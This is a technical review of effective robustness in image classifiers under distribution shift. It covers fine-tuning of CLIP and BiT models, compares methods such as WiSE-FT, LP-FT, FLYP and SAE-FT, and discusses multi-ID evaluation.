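Captions don't seem to be necessary for a high ρ. Andreassen and colleagues tested a JFT-pretrained BiT model on ImageNet without further training, using a hand-made map between JFT and ImageNet classes. Its ρ on ImageNet-V2 matched zero-shot CLIP's, though its ImageNet accuracy was about 5 points lower. They conclude that zero-shot use explains much of CLIP's high ρ, but both models were also pretrained on very large datasets.

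The choice of fine-tuning examples also affects ρ. When Andreassen and colleagues fine-tuned on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, ρ was higher with the hardest images than with random ones, and lower with the easiest. Hard images may resemble CIFAR-10.1 more closely, since earlier work suggests that CIFAR-10.1 is somewhat harder than CIFAR-10. But training only on hard images lowered ID accuracy.

A higher peak in effective robustness does not guarantee a more robust model at the end of fine-tuning. In *ImageNet-RIB Benchmark*, Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned pretrained models on a set of related specialised datasets, then tested them on shifted data. They found that pretraining on a large dataset does not always make the fine-tuned model robust.

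### The ending depends on the OOD test set

Andreassen and colleagues fine-tuned the largest JFT-pretrained BiT model on ImageNet and evaluated the same checkpoints on three OOD test sets. On ImageNet-V2, ρ fell to about zero. On ObjectNet and ImageNet-R, it also fell from its peak but remained above zero when training ended, with OOD accuracy around 60% on both. So the finding that effective robustness vanishes during fine-tuning holds for ImageNet-V2 and CIFAR-10.1, which both repeat the original collection process, but not for distribution shift in general.

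Andreassen and colleagues do not know why the outcomes differ. One plausible reason is that JFT contains objects in styles and settings that ImageNet lacks, and that some of what the model learned from them remains useful after fine-tuning. This knowledge would help less on ImageNet-V2 because it is so similar to ImageNet. Ordinary models also lose far more accuracy on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet-V2, which leaves more room for a positive ρ.

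### Falling ρ and falling OOD accuracy

ρ can fall even when accuracy on the shifted data rises, so τ matters here too. Adapting CLIP to ImageNet lowered ρ on both ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-R. The adapted model is still the better choice for photographs like those in ImageNet-V2, where its accuracy is 5.8 percentage points higher than the zero-shot model's. For paintings and sculptures like those in ImageNet-R, the zero-shot model is more accurate by 4.7 points.

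Average accuracy over several OOD test sets often falls during fine-tuning, as it did over the five sets for the CLIP model that Suzuki and colleagues fine-tuned. For a smaller CLIP model, *The Geometry of Robustness* reports that ImageNet accuracy rose from 63.4% to 74.9%, while average OOD accuracy fell by less than 1 point. The size and even the sign of the average change depend on how many of the test sets resemble ImageNet-V2.

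*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) offers one explanation for why OOD accuracy itself can fall. Training all the weights gave an average of 85% ID and 59% OOD accuracy over ten distribution shifts, while linear probing gave 83% and 66%. The proposed explanation is that training changes the features the network computes for ID images more than those it computes for OOD images. A final layer fitted to the changed features may then work poorly on OOD images.

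The features themselves can also get worse. *Feature Protection For Out-of-distribution Generalization* (2024) tested this by saving the network at several points during fine-tuning, refitting the final layer on each version's features, and measuring how well it classified sketches. Accuracy dropped as fine-tuning went on, so the original final layer was not the only problem.

Distorted features cannot explain every decline in ρ, however. Fitting the final layer to ImageNet's labels removed the effective robustness of the adapted CLIP model and the BiT models on ImageNet-V2, although their features never changed.

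A model with a ρ of zero can still differ from an ordinary ImageNet classifier. Andreassen and colleagues tested whether pretrained models share the baseline models' mistakes, as Mania and Sra's explanation of the line assumes. At its peak ρ, the BiT model made mistakes unusually different from those of the baseline models, but after fine-tuning it behaved much more like them. An adapted CLIP model had a ρ of about zero but still differed from the baseline models more than they differed from each other.

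### Attempts to keep ρ high

Andreassen and colleagues tried several ways to preserve ρ and found none that worked at high accuracy. They tested whether the model loses ρ because it forgets its pretraining task. A ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet fell from 69% to 39% accuracy on ImageNet by the time it reached 92% on CIFAR-10. Mixing ImageNet images into the fine-tuning data kept ImageNet accuracy at 63%, but ρ on CIFAR-10.1 declined just as before. Even 100 batches of ImageNet images for every batch of CIFAR-10 images did not help.

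They also kept the pretrained final layer, by mapping CIFAR-10's classes to ImageNet's, and added a penalty for moving its weights away from their pretrained values. A weak penalty didn't preserve ρ, and a strong one kept the model from reaching high ID accuracy. Gradually removing the easy images from the training data had no effect on ρ. Switching to hard images at the end raised ρ but lowered ID accuracy. These experiments used CIFAR-10, so similar methods might still work on other datasets.

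In 2021, Andreassen and colleagues reported that no known model combined a high ρ with state-of-the-art accuracy. The largest BASIC model came much closer. Without fine-tuning, it reached 85.7% on ImageNet and 80.6% on ImageNet-V2. Andreassen and colleagues' line predicts 76.2% on ImageNet-V2 at that ImageNet accuracy, so the model's ρ is +4.4 points. The adapted CLIP model has nearly the same ImageNet accuracy but scores 4.7 points lower on ImageNet-V2. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training on ImageNet, because BASIC had far more pretraining data and zero-shot models seem to follow their own trend. Still, BASIC's results show that a model can have both high ID accuracy and a clearly positive ρ, which is what robust fine-tuning methods such as WiSE-FT aim for.

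## How have robust fine-tuning methods been scored?

None of the remedies that Andreassen and colleagues tried kept ρ high at high accuracy. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, proposed another, WiSE-FT, and papers from 2026 still compare new methods with it. It fine-tunes the zero-shot model in the usual way and then averages the weights from before and after. If θ₀ stands for the weights of the zero-shot model and θ₁ for those of the fine-tuned model, WiSE-FT uses

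θ(α) = (1 − α) · θ₀ + α · θ₁,

where the mixing coefficient α lies between 0 and 1. A weight that fine-tuning moved from 0.20 to 0.30 becomes 0.25 at α = 0.5. The result is a single network, so it costs no more to run than either of the two.

Averaging the weights of two networks that started from different random weights usually gives a network no better than guessing. WiSE-FT probably avoids this because fine-tuning starts from θ₀ and stays in the region where averaging works. The method also needs a model that can classify images without fine-tuning, as CLIP can.

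### Height above the ImageNet line

Wortsman and colleagues plot OOD accuracy against ImageNet accuracy and call a model robust if it lies above the baseline trend, meaning its ρ is positive. Their main results table lists only accuracies, so readers have to estimate ρ from the plots.

For ViT-L/14@336px, the best version of CLIP, the zero-shot model scored 76.6% on ImageNet and 73.4% on average over the five usual shifts. Standard fine-tuning of all the weights gave 86.2% and 68.6%. WiSE-FT with α = 0.5 gave 86.8% and 76.9%, so it beat both models on both measures. It also beat the zero-shot model on each of the five shifts, by margins ranging from 0.4 points on ImageNet-R to 9.0 on ImageNet-V2. About half of its average gain over the zero-shot model comes from ImageNet-V2.

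Simply mixing two models can also produce a positive ρ, as the last section explained, so WiSE-FT should be compared with such a mixture. A classifier that picked the zero-shot or the fine-tuned model at random for each image, with equal odds, would score 81.4% on ImageNet and 71.0% under shift. WiSE-FT scores more than 5 points higher on both.

The zero-shot and fine-tuned models seem to complement each other. Wortsman and colleagues studied this in a simpler version of the method that trains only the final layer. In that version, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the two models' class scores, so the more confident model tends to determine the prediction when they disagree. The fine-tuned model was more confident on ImageNet, and the zero-shot model under shift. On every shifted test set except ImageNet-V2, the zero-shot model overrode the fine-tuned one more often than the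 reverse.

### Why a curve says more than a point

Each value of α gives a different model, and these models trace a curve on the scatter plot from the zero-shot model to the fine-tuned one. Wortsman and colleagues computed the curve at α steps of 0.05, which requires no further training. The table shows part of the curve for ViT-L/14@336px. Its last two columns come from applying the ImageNet-V2 line of Andreassen and colleagues to the published accuracies.

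| α | ImageNet | Mean of five shifts | ImageNet-V2 | Predicted on ImageNet-V2 | ρ on ImageNet-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero-shot) | 76.6 | 73.4 | 70.5 | 64.7 | +5.8 |
| 0.10 | 80.4 | 75.5 | 74.2 | 69.3 | +4.9 |
| 0.25 | 84.2 | 77.1 | 77.5 | 74.2 | +3.3 |
| 0.40 | 86.2 | 77.3 | 79.2 | 76.9 | +2.3 |
| 0.50 | 86.8 | 76.9 | 79.5 | 77.7 | +1.8 |
| 0.75 | 87.0 | 74.1 | 78.8 | 78.0 | +0.8 |
| 1 (standard fine-tuning) | 86.2 | 68.6 | 76.8 | 76.9 | −0.1 |

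The curve makes it possible to compare two methods at the same ID accuracy. WiSE-FT with α = 0.40 and standard fine-tuning both score 86.2% on ImageNet, so the baseline trend predicts the same OOD accuracy for both. The prediction cancels out when one subtracts their ρ, and the whole difference of 8.7 points in mean OOD accuracy is a difference in effective robustness, whichever line one uses. (This is only approximate for test sets such as ImageNet-R, where ID accuracy should come from the matching classes.)

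Comparing methods at a single point each is often inconclusive. For ALIGN, a model similar to CLIP but trained on other data, standard fine-tuning gave 88.2% on ImageNet and 75.0% under shift, while WiSE-FT with α = 0.5 gave 86.3% and 78.4%. These numbers alone don't rule out that WiSE-FT is just a gentler form of fine-tuning that gives up some ID accuracy for OOD accuracy. The rest of the curve is evidence against this, because some values of α match or slightly exceed the fine-tuned model's ImageNet accuracy.

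The best α depends on the score used. For ViT-L/14@336px, ImageNet accuracy is highest between 0.60 and 0.70, and mean OOD accuracy is highest at 0.35. On ImageNet-V2, ρ is highest at 0, the zero-shot model, and falls steadily as α rises. At α = 0.5, WiSE-FT keeps roughly a third of the zero-shot model's ρ. Choosing α to maximise ρ on ImageNet-V2 would lower accuracy on that test set by 9 points compared with α = 0.5.

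### Small changes in training, large changes in the score

Wortsman and colleagues also varied the settings of standard fine-tuning on a smaller CLIP model, ViT-B/16. After ten epochs, learning rates of 3·10⁻⁵ and 3·10⁻⁶ gave ImageNet accuracies only 0.3 points apart, but accuracy under shift differed by as much as 8 points. A 0.3-point difference on ImageNet changes the predicted accuracy on ImageNet-V2 by only about 0.4 points. Nearly all of an 8-point gap would therefore count as effective robustness, even though both models come from standard fine-tuning.

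People normally choose a learning rate by accuracy on held-out ID data, which would hardly distinguish these two models. ID accuracy can even be higher for the less robust model. Raising the learning rate from 10⁻⁷ to 3·10⁻⁵ improved ImageNet accuracy by 5 points and lowered accuracy under shift by 8 points.

A comparison between a carefully tuned new method and a baseline run with default settings is hard to interpret. If the new method gains 4 points under shift, a different learning rate might have given standard fine-tuning the same 4 points. Wortsman and colleagues therefore compared the WiSE-FT curve with many versions of the alternatives. They changed the learning rate and the number of epochs, stopped training early, and added a penalty for moving away from the zero-shot weights. None of these reached the best WiSE-FT curve. The only alternative that reached it was an exponential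 moving average, a running average of the weights during training, which is closely related to WiSE-FT.

Baselines from different papers can also have the same ImageNet accuracy but different accuracy under distribution shift. Wortsman and colleagues report 81.3% on ImageNet for standard fine-tuning of ViT-B/16, and their figures for ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A average 54.9%. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) uses a baseline from a 2025 paper by Kim and colleagues, which also scores 81.3% on ImageNet but averages 59.1% on the same four shifts. A method that beat the first baseline by 4 points would score about the same as the second.

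### Who chooses α?

The results of Wortsman and colleagues include a row for the "optimal" α, which for ViT-L/14@336px lists 87.1% on ImageNet and 77.4% under shift. They chose α separately for each column, so no single model achieved both numbers. The ImageNet number comes from α between 0.60 and 0.70, and the number under shift comes from α = 0.35. The row shows how much a better choice of α could improve accuracy, but it shouldn't be compared with another method's result from one model.

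It also relies on the OOD test sets to choose α. Users who fine-tune a model for unknown conditions have no labelled data from them, so they can't choose α this way. If researchers pick α by its accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch and then report that accuracy, they overestimate accuracy on new sketches, and overestimate it much more for a different kind of shift. The same applies to choosing the learning rate or penalty strength. Giving every method the same number of tries on the OOD sets makes the comparison fairer, but the accuracies are still optimistic.

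An alternative is to choose α using only ID data. For ViT-L/14@336px, the values of α with the highest ImageNet accuracy have a mean OOD accuracy 1.4 to 2.5 points below the best on the curve. For ViT-B/16, the gap is 2.1 to 3.7 points. Both models are still much more accurate under distribution shift than their fully fine-tuned versions.

Another option is to fix α in advance, and Wortsman and colleagues recommend 0.5 for users who know nothing about the target data. On the five ImageNet shifts, this gives a mean OOD accuracy within 0.5 points of the best α for either model. The recommendation is itself based on OOD results, but a single value that works for many models and shifts leaves much less room for overfitting than choosing a new value each time.

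The default of α = 0.5 works less well on the video test set YTBB-Robust, where WiSE-FT scored 89.7%, the fine-tuned model 66.5%, and the zero-shot model 95.8%. Wortsman and colleagues count this as a gain of 23.2 points over fine-tuning, but it is also a loss of 6.1 points compared with the zero-shot model.

Results conflict on wildlife photographs from new camera locations. The score is macro F1, which combines missed animals and false alarms for each species and averages over species. Wortsman and colleagues found that WiSE-FT with α = 0.5 raised macro F1 from 39.9 to 46.1 for ViT-L/14@336px. With the smaller ViT-B/16, Morelli and colleagues obtained 30.8 at α = 0.5 and 33.1 at a tuned α of 0.8, both below the 35.6 they list for standard fine-tuning. The zero-shot ViT-B/16 scores only 11.0 on these photographs, so averaging its weights with the fine-tuned model's may lower the score. But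 the 35.6 again comes from Kim and colleagues, so different training settings could explain part of the gap.

### How LP-FT and FLYP were scored

LP-FT comes from *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar et al., 2022). It trains only the final layer first, then trains all the weights from that starting point, to reduce how much the features change. Kumar and colleagues compared methods by their average ID and OOD accuracy over ten shifts. These averages don't show how much of an OOD gain would be expected from the ID gain alone.

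FLYP, which Goyal and colleagues proposed in 2023, continues CLIP's original training with the class names as captions and updates both the image and text networks. Later comparisons also report it as a pair of accuracies, but their results differ. Morelli and colleagues list it at 82.6% on ImageNet and 60.6% under shift for ViT-B/16, 1.3 and 1.5 points above standard fine-tuning. In *The Geometry of Robustness*, which uses the smaller ViT-B/32 and three shifts, FLYP is 2.7 points below standard fine-tuning on ImageNet and 0.3 points above it under shift. These results don't contradict each other, because the models and test sets differ, and the amount of tuning could matter as much as the method.

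### Three methods from 2026

Morelli and colleagues introduced SAE-FT in May 2026. They train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each image embedding as a combination of a few features from a long list (16 out of 2,048 for ViT-B/16). During fine-tuning, a penalty discourages the model from using features that the zero-shot model did not use for the same image.

Morelli and colleagues report only accuracies for SAE-FT, with no ρ or curve over α, and they leave out ObjectNet. SAE-FT reached 82.9% on ImageNet and averaged 64.6% on the other four shifts, compared with 81.7% and 64.4% for WiSE-FT with α = 0.5. The lead of 0.2 points in mean OOD accuracy doesn't account for SAE-FT's lead of 1.2 points on ImageNet. On the WiSE-FT curve that Wortsman and colleagues published for the same model, ImageNet accuracy peaks at 82.6%, and the models at that peak average at most 62.8% on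 the four shifts. SAE-FT is therefore ahead by nearly 2 points at about equal ID accuracy. WiSE-FT can beat SAE-FT's OOD average, with 64.9% at α = 0.40, but its ImageNet accuracy is then only 80.5%.

Most of this advantage does not depend on the autoencoder. Morelli and colleagues tried a plain penalty on the squared change in each image's embedding, and it gave 82.8% on ImageNet and 64.5% under shift. They acknowledge that the gain over this simpler penalty is marginal and present interpretability as the main benefit. Varying the strength of SAE-FT's penalty traces a short curve, from 83.2% and 64.3% with the weakest penalty to 82.5% and 64.7% with the strongest. They also tuned both SAE-FT and WiSE-FT on SigLIP2, a newer model, where SAE-FT scored higher by 0.5 points on ImageNet and 0.2 under shift.

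*Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, May 2026) penalises complicated model behaviour. The method blends pairs of images in different proportions and fits a polynomial to how the model's output changes with the blend. The penalty grows with the weight of the higher-degree terms. For ViT-B/16, it raised ImageNet accuracy from 81.35% to 82.19% and mean accuracy across five distribution shifts from 53.69% to 55.29%, averaged over three runs.

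Zhang and colleagues' table compares the penalty only with standard fine-tuning, but they also plot the full α curve for both, and the curve with the penalty is better throughout. This is stronger evidence than the two averages because it shows that adding the penalty improves WiSE-FT. The penalty alone is much less effective than WiSE-FT, which averages 63.0% on the same five shifts with α = 0.5 in Wortsman and colleagues' results. Zhang and colleagues do not report ρ with their results.

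*The Geometry of Robustness* (March 2026) proposes GRACE, which steers training towards weights where small changes barely affect the loss. GRACE is also meant to withstand deliberate attacks on the input, and it classifies 25.4% of attacked ImageNet images correctly, against 0% for standard fine-tuning. On unattacked images it does slightly worse than standard fine-tuning, with 74.2% against 74.9% on ImageNet and an average of 54.4% against 56.0% across three distribution shifts. The main results are accuracies and include neither ρ nor an α curve.

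The abstract gives GRACE's OOD accuracy as 57.0%, not 54.4%. The higher figure matches the midpoint between 54.4% and 59.6%, GRACE's average on eight other datasets, which include cars, flowers and satellite images. Those datasets have different classes from ImageNet, so they test whether the model still recognises other things, and the ImageNet trend line does not apply to them. The choice of average can change whether OOD accuracy rises or falls. The last section quoted a small fall during standard fine-tuning from this paper, which was measured on the mixed average. On the three ImageNet shifts alone, the mean rose by 0.4 points. Neither average includes ImageNet-A, where standard fine-tuning lost 10 points.

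### What ρ adds to the reported accuracies

All three papers report accuracy on ImageNet-V2, so one can calculate ρ there with the line of Andreassen and colleagues. These are the values for ViT-B/16, with the standard fine-tuning run of Zhang and colleagues as the baseline:

| Method | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | Predicted | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.3 | 61.9 | 55.4 | +6.5 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 81.4 | 70.9 | 70.5 | +0.4 |
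| Simplicity penalty | 82.2 | 72.0 | 71.5 | +0.5 |
| WiSE-FT, α = 0.5 | 81.7 | 72.8 | 70.9 | +1.9 |
| Plain penalty on embeddings | 82.8 | 73.9 | 72.3 | +1.6 |
| SAE-FT | 82.9 | 73.9 | 72.4 | +1.5 |

The simplicity penalty improved accuracy on ImageNet-V2 by 1.1 points, almost exactly what the trend predicts from its higher ImageNet accuracy. Its gains on the other shifts might be stronger evidence of effective robustness, but the largest, 3.2 points on ImageNet-A, is hard to judge because the trend there is steep.

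SAE-FT is more accurate than WiSE-FT on ImageNet-V2 but has a slightly lower ρ. With 10,000 test images, a 0.4-point difference is too small to rank them, and any ranking would hold only for this test set and baseline.

For ViT-B/32, the figures in *The Geometry of Robustness* give a ρ of +0.7 for GRACE, +1.1 for standard fine-tuning and +3.6 for WiSE-FT. But the WiSE-FT model is 2.7 points less accurate on ImageNet-V2 than the standard fine-tuned model, so its relative robustness compared with standard fine-tuning is negative. Its ρ is higher only because its ImageNet accuracy is 4.7 points lower.

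## Why does the choice of in-distribution test set matter?

All the values of ρ given so far for CLIP use ImageNet as the ID test set, but ImageNet is not strictly in-distribution for zero-shot CLIP. In 2023, Shi and colleagues showed that the choice of ID test set can determine which of two groups of models looks more robust.

### How the order reverses

Shi and colleagues compared 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, about 15 million captioned photographs from Flickr. The ImageNet models included ordinary classifiers and CLIP models trained on captions that just named the class, such as "A photo of a dog". The OOD test set was ImageNet-V2. Each group of models closely followed its own line.

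Shi and colleagues plotted accuracy on ImageNet-V2 against accuracy on ImageNet, and the line for the YFCC models lay above the line for the ImageNet models, except at very low accuracies. This makes the YFCC models look more robust, as earlier papers had concluded. They then plotted the same ImageNet-V2 accuracies for the same models against accuracy on held-out images from YFCC, and the ImageNet models' line was mostly above the YFCC models' line.

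The reason is that a model tends to score low on an ID test set unlike its training data. The trend then predicts a low OOD accuracy for it, which is easy to beat. These invented accuracies, in per cent, show the effect for two models:

| Training data | ImageNet | YFCC test set | ImageNet-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 47 | 38 | 35 |
| YFCC | 42 | 45 | 35 |

The ImageNet-trained and YFCC-trained models have the same OOD accuracy. If ImageNet is the ID set, a line with slope 1 on the logit scale through the ImageNet-trained model predicts 30.5% for the YFCC-trained model, whose ρ is therefore +4.5 points. If YFCC is the ID set, the same kind of line through the YFCC-trained model predicts 28.7% for the ImageNet-trained model, whose ρ is therefore +6.3 points. Each model looks robust when the ID set is from the distribution it was not trained on.

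Shi and colleagues found the same reversal between models trained on CIFAR-10 and models trained on ImageNet, after mapping ImageNet's classes to CIFAR-10's. On CIFAR-10.2, the ImageNet models are more accurate than CIFAR-10 models with the same CIFAR-10 accuracy, but less accurate than CIFAR-10 models with the same ImageNet accuracy.

But the order doesn't always reverse. On ImageNet-R, the YFCC models were ahead when ImageNet was the ID set, and the two groups were about level when YFCC was. ImageNet-V2 may be a special case because it repeats ImageNet's collection process. When YFCC is the ID set, the ImageNet models have in effect trained for ImageNet-V2, so we should expect them to beat the prediction. They have no such advantage on the paintings and sculptures of ImageNet-R.

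The same mismatch may have affected older results. Taori and colleagues found that, among models more accurate than ResNet-50, the main ones with a positive ρ had trained on much more data than ImageNet, although some models with extra data had no positive ρ.

It suggests another reason why ρ falls during fine-tuning. Training on ImageNet's labels makes the ImageNet validation set in-distribution. ID accuracy rises, which raises the predicted OOD accuracy even if the model forgets nothing. This could account for much of the decline in ρ on ImageNet-V2, where OOD accuracy also goes up, but it can't explain why accuracy itself falls on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A.

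### Predicting from two ID accuracies

Shi and colleagues propose to predict OOD accuracy from several ID accuracies at once, with one ID test set for each training distribution. They call this multi-ID evaluation, and the older method single-ID evaluation. If a model has accuracy x on one ID test set and y on the other, the baseline trend is

β(x, y) = expit(w_x · logit(x) + w_y · logit(y) + b),

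and ρ is again the actual OOD accuracy minus the predicted one. The two slopes w_x and w_y and the intercept b come, as before, from a least-squares regression on the baseline models. In a three-dimensional plot on the logit scale, β is a plane, and the models should lie close to it if they are all about equally robust.

For the two invented models above, suppose w_x and w_y are both 0.5 and b is −0.34. The plane predicts 34.4% on ImageNet-V2 for the ImageNet-trained model and 35.4% for the YFCC-trained one. Both reached 35%, so their ρ values are +0.6 and −0.4 points, both close to zero.

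The regression needs baseline models with varied combinations of the two ID accuracies. If all the models had trained on the same data, the two accuracies would rise together and their effects would be hard to separate. Shi and colleagues therefore trained models on each dataset alone, on random subsets containing 5% to 50% of it, and on mixtures of two datasets in various proportions. Most of the models were ResNets of different sizes.

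Shi and colleagues made two main comparisons. The first, between ImageNet and YFCC, used 103 models: 36 trained on ImageNet, 13 on YFCC and 54 on mixtures. The second, between ImageNet and LAION, used 107 models: 37 trained on ImageNet, 14 on LAION and 56 on mixtures. For LAION, they trained on a random sample of 15 million image-text pairs from LAION-400M, a public dataset collected from the web.

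YFCC and LAION have no class labels, so Shi and colleagues labeled the ID test images automatically, by searching the users' tags in YFCC and the whole text in LAION for the names of ImageNet classes. They kept an image only if its text matched exactly one class. From every class with at least 100 such images, they moved 50 from the training data to the test set. This gave 22,550 test images in 451 classes for YFCC and 20,400 in 408 classes for LAION. Some labels must be wrong, because a caption can name something that the picture doesn't show. In each comparison, they computed accuracy only on the classes that all the test sets share.

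The method assumes that the two ID test sets resemble each other more than either resembles the OOD test set. In principle it extends to three or more training datasets, but each additional dataset requires many more trained models.

### How much the second accuracy explains

Accuracy on the second ID test set improved the fit in every case. The table gives r² and the mean absolute error (MAE) in percentage points.

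| Comparison | OOD test set | r², single-ID | r², multi-ID | MAE, single-ID | MAE, multi-ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet and YFCC | ImageNet-V2 | 0.990 | 0.999 | 1.44 | 0.54 |
| ImageNet and YFCC | ImageNet-R | 0.879 | 0.965 | 2.55 | 1.30 |
| ImageNet and YFCC | ImageNet-Sketch | 0.928 | 0.945 | 1.56 | 1.31 |
| ImageNet and YFCC | ObjectNet | 0.903 | 0.936 | 2.60 | 1.98 |
| ImageNet and LAION | ImageNet-V2 | 0.992 | 0.999 | 1.33 | 0.51 |
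| ImageNet and LAION | ImageNet-R | 0.216 | 0.982 | 9.23 | 1.32 |
| ImageNet and LAION | ImageNet-Sketch | 0.281 | 0.937 | 7.90 | 2.10 |
| ImageNet and LAION | ObjectNet | 0.849 | 0.906 | 2.88 | 2.38 |

The biggest improvements are for LAION on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, where ImageNet accuracy alone predicts very little. The single-ID line in this table is fitted to all the models in a comparison, including the LAION models. On ImageNet-R, no single line could fit both the ImageNet and LAION models well, so the fitted line runs between them, with the ImageNet models 9.5 points below it on average and the LAION models 9.5 points above.

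Averaged over the four OOD test sets, the groups have these values of ρ:

| Comparison | Training data | ρ, single-ID | ρ, multi-ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet and YFCC | ImageNet | −1.57 | +0.07 |
| ImageNet and YFCC | YFCC | +2.59 | +0.77 |
| ImageNet and YFCC | Mixtures | +0.73 | −0.03 |
| ImageNet and LAION | ImageNet | −5.05 | −0.02 |
| ImageNet and LAION | LAION | +5.96 | 0.00 |
| ImageNet and LAION | Mixtures | +3.32 | +0.16 |

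The single-ID line is fitted to all the models, so the +5.96 for LAION understates the LAION models' lead over the ImageNet models, which is 11.0 points in single-ID ρ. Earlier papers fitted their line to ImageNet models alone, which would give the CLIP models a ρ of roughly the whole gap. In the multi-ID evaluation, the gap shrinks to 0.02 points. The gap between the YFCC and ImageNet models shrinks from 4.2 points to 0.7.

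The LAION models' multi-ID ρ averages zero but varies somewhat between test sets. It is +1.8 on ObjectNet, about zero on ImageNet-V2, −0.7 on ImageNet-R and −1.1 on ImageNet-Sketch. These values are small compared with the single-ID values of +9.5 on ImageNet-R and +8.7 on ImageNet-Sketch.

### Models left out of the fit

Adding a predictor to a least-squares regression never lowers r² on the data used for the fit, even if the predictor is useless. But with 107 models, a predictor made of random numbers would raise an r² of 0.216 by less than 0.01 on average, and the increase from adding LAION accuracy is too large to explain this way. LAION accuracy clearly carries information about OOD accuracy, at least for the models in the fit.

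Shi and colleagues tested whether the plane also works for downloaded models that they had not used to fit it. Some came from OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, and others from Mu and colleagues, who trained both ordinary CLIP models and a variant called SLIP. SLIP also trains the image network to recognise two altered versions of one picture as the same. The figures below are averages over the same four OOD test sets.

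| Models | Training data | ρ, single-ID | ρ, multi-ID | MAE, single-ID | MAE, multi-ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | LAION | +22.59 | +1.30 | 22.59 | 2.63 |
| OpenCLIP | YFCC | +5.98 | +1.26 | 5.98 | 1.77 |
| CLIP, from Mu and colleagues | YFCC | +5.35 | −1.34 | 5.57 | 2.09 |
| SLIP | YFCC | +10.56 | +3.19 | 10.56 | 3.67 |

The multi-ID prediction is much better for all four groups, so overfitting can't be the main reason for the improvement. But it is less accurate for some individual test sets. The +1.30 for OpenCLIP on LAION combines +7.5 points on ImageNet-R with small negative values on ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet. On ImageNet-R, the baseline models were on average only 1.3 points from the plane.

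These OpenCLIP models were trained on all of LAION-400M, about 27 times as much data as the LAION models in the fit used. They are probably much more accurate than those models, so the plane has to be extrapolated to reach them. The extra 7.5 points could be effective robustness, or the trend may not follow a plane that far out. The OpenCLIP models' scores are also almost identical, so they amount to little more than one test case.

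For the CLIP models from Mu and colleagues, the multi-ID prediction had a larger error on ImageNet-Sketch than the single-ID prediction (4.2 points against 1.5). SLIP's ρ stayed above 5 points on both ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. Shi and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about SLIP, because its altered images may count as a change to the training distribution. They also re-scored WiSE-FT and ordinary fine-tuned models, and they have the same doubt about WiSE-FT.

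### Does multi-ID evaluation control for too much?

Even if controlling for accuracy on the pretraining data improves the prediction, it's a separate question whether one should control for it. Suppose a web dataset contains many drawings, and a CLIP model learns from them. The model will then do better on ImageNet-Sketch and on a test set sampled from the web data, which also contains drawings. Multi-ID evaluation uses the high accuracy on web data to predict high accuracy on sketches, so ρ is near zero. Yet the model is better at sketches than an ImageNet classifier with the same ImageNet accuracy, because of the diverse data it learned from.

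Accuracy on the pretraining data may be what statisticians call a mediator, a step between the cause and the effect. Controlling for a mediator removes part of the effect being measured.

Testing the plane on models left out of the fit doesn't resolve this objection, because those models also trained on YFCC or LAION. A plane that only captures how much those datasets help on each OOD test set would still predict these models' OOD accuracy well. A model's two ID accuracies together nearly identify its training data. If its LAION accuracy is high for its ImageNet accuracy, it probably trained on LAION. The regression can therefore bring the average ρ of both groups close to zero, whatever the cause of the gap between them.

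We would expect a smooth transition between datasets under either reading, so requiring the plane to fit models trained on mixtures as well is not a stricter test. In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) trained CLIP on YFCC and LAION in different proportions, keeping the total at 15 million examples. As the share of LAION rose, the trend line moved gradually from the YFCC line to the LAION line. Using all 30 million examples from both sources gave nearly the same line as an equal mixture of 15 million. Adding a second source therefore diluted the robustness of the better one, regardless of the total amount of data.

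There is some evidence that the contents of the pretraining data matter in the way the objection supposes. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) reports that training CLIP on different splits of a dataset changed its ρ on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch but hardly at all on test sets of natural images. On DomainNet, which has several visual styles, ρ changed strongly for every style except real photographs. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch are also the test sets on which LAION accuracy made the most difference in the regressions of Shi and colleagues. LAION accuracy may partly be a proxy for how many drawings and paintings a model has seen.

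One could test this by removing artwork from the LAION test set and fitting the plane again. If the LAION models' ρ on sketches then rose well above zero, much of the original control would have come from artwork in the ID set, but the objection would be much weaker if ρ stayed near zero. Shi and colleagues acknowledge a related difficulty, that the usual OOD test sets may be more familiar to models pretrained on web data than to ImageNet classifiers.

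### What it means that data determine robustness

The objection bears on a well-known claim about CLIP. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) considered five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the size of the training set, its distribution, the use of language in training, the use of text prompts at test time, and the contrastive loss used as the training objective. They concluded that the training distribution is the main cause and that the other factors contribute little or nothing.

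To isolate the effect of language, they recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of ImageNet's training images. They trained a CLIP model on these images and their text, and an ordinary classifier on the same images with class labels. The two kinds of model followed roughly the same trend on most of the shifts, and neither was nearly as robust as OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from OpenAI's trained text network raised accuracy but not ρ.

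They also tried the reverse, removing most of the language from YFCC. They took an image network pretrained on the YFCC pictures without captions and fine-tuned it as a classifier. To get labels, they searched the captions for class names, which labeled only 11% of the images. This classifier scored 35.7% on ImageNet and 18.8% on average under shift, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the captions. Its ρ was similar to CLIP's.

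The other factors took less work to rule out. Contrastive methods trained on ImageNet images alone showed little or no ρ. Fang and colleagues also tried over a hundred variations of the prompts. Some raised ρ, but only by lowering accuracy, as mixing CLIP with a random classifier would also have done. They ruled out training set size based on earlier work, including that of Miller and colleagues.

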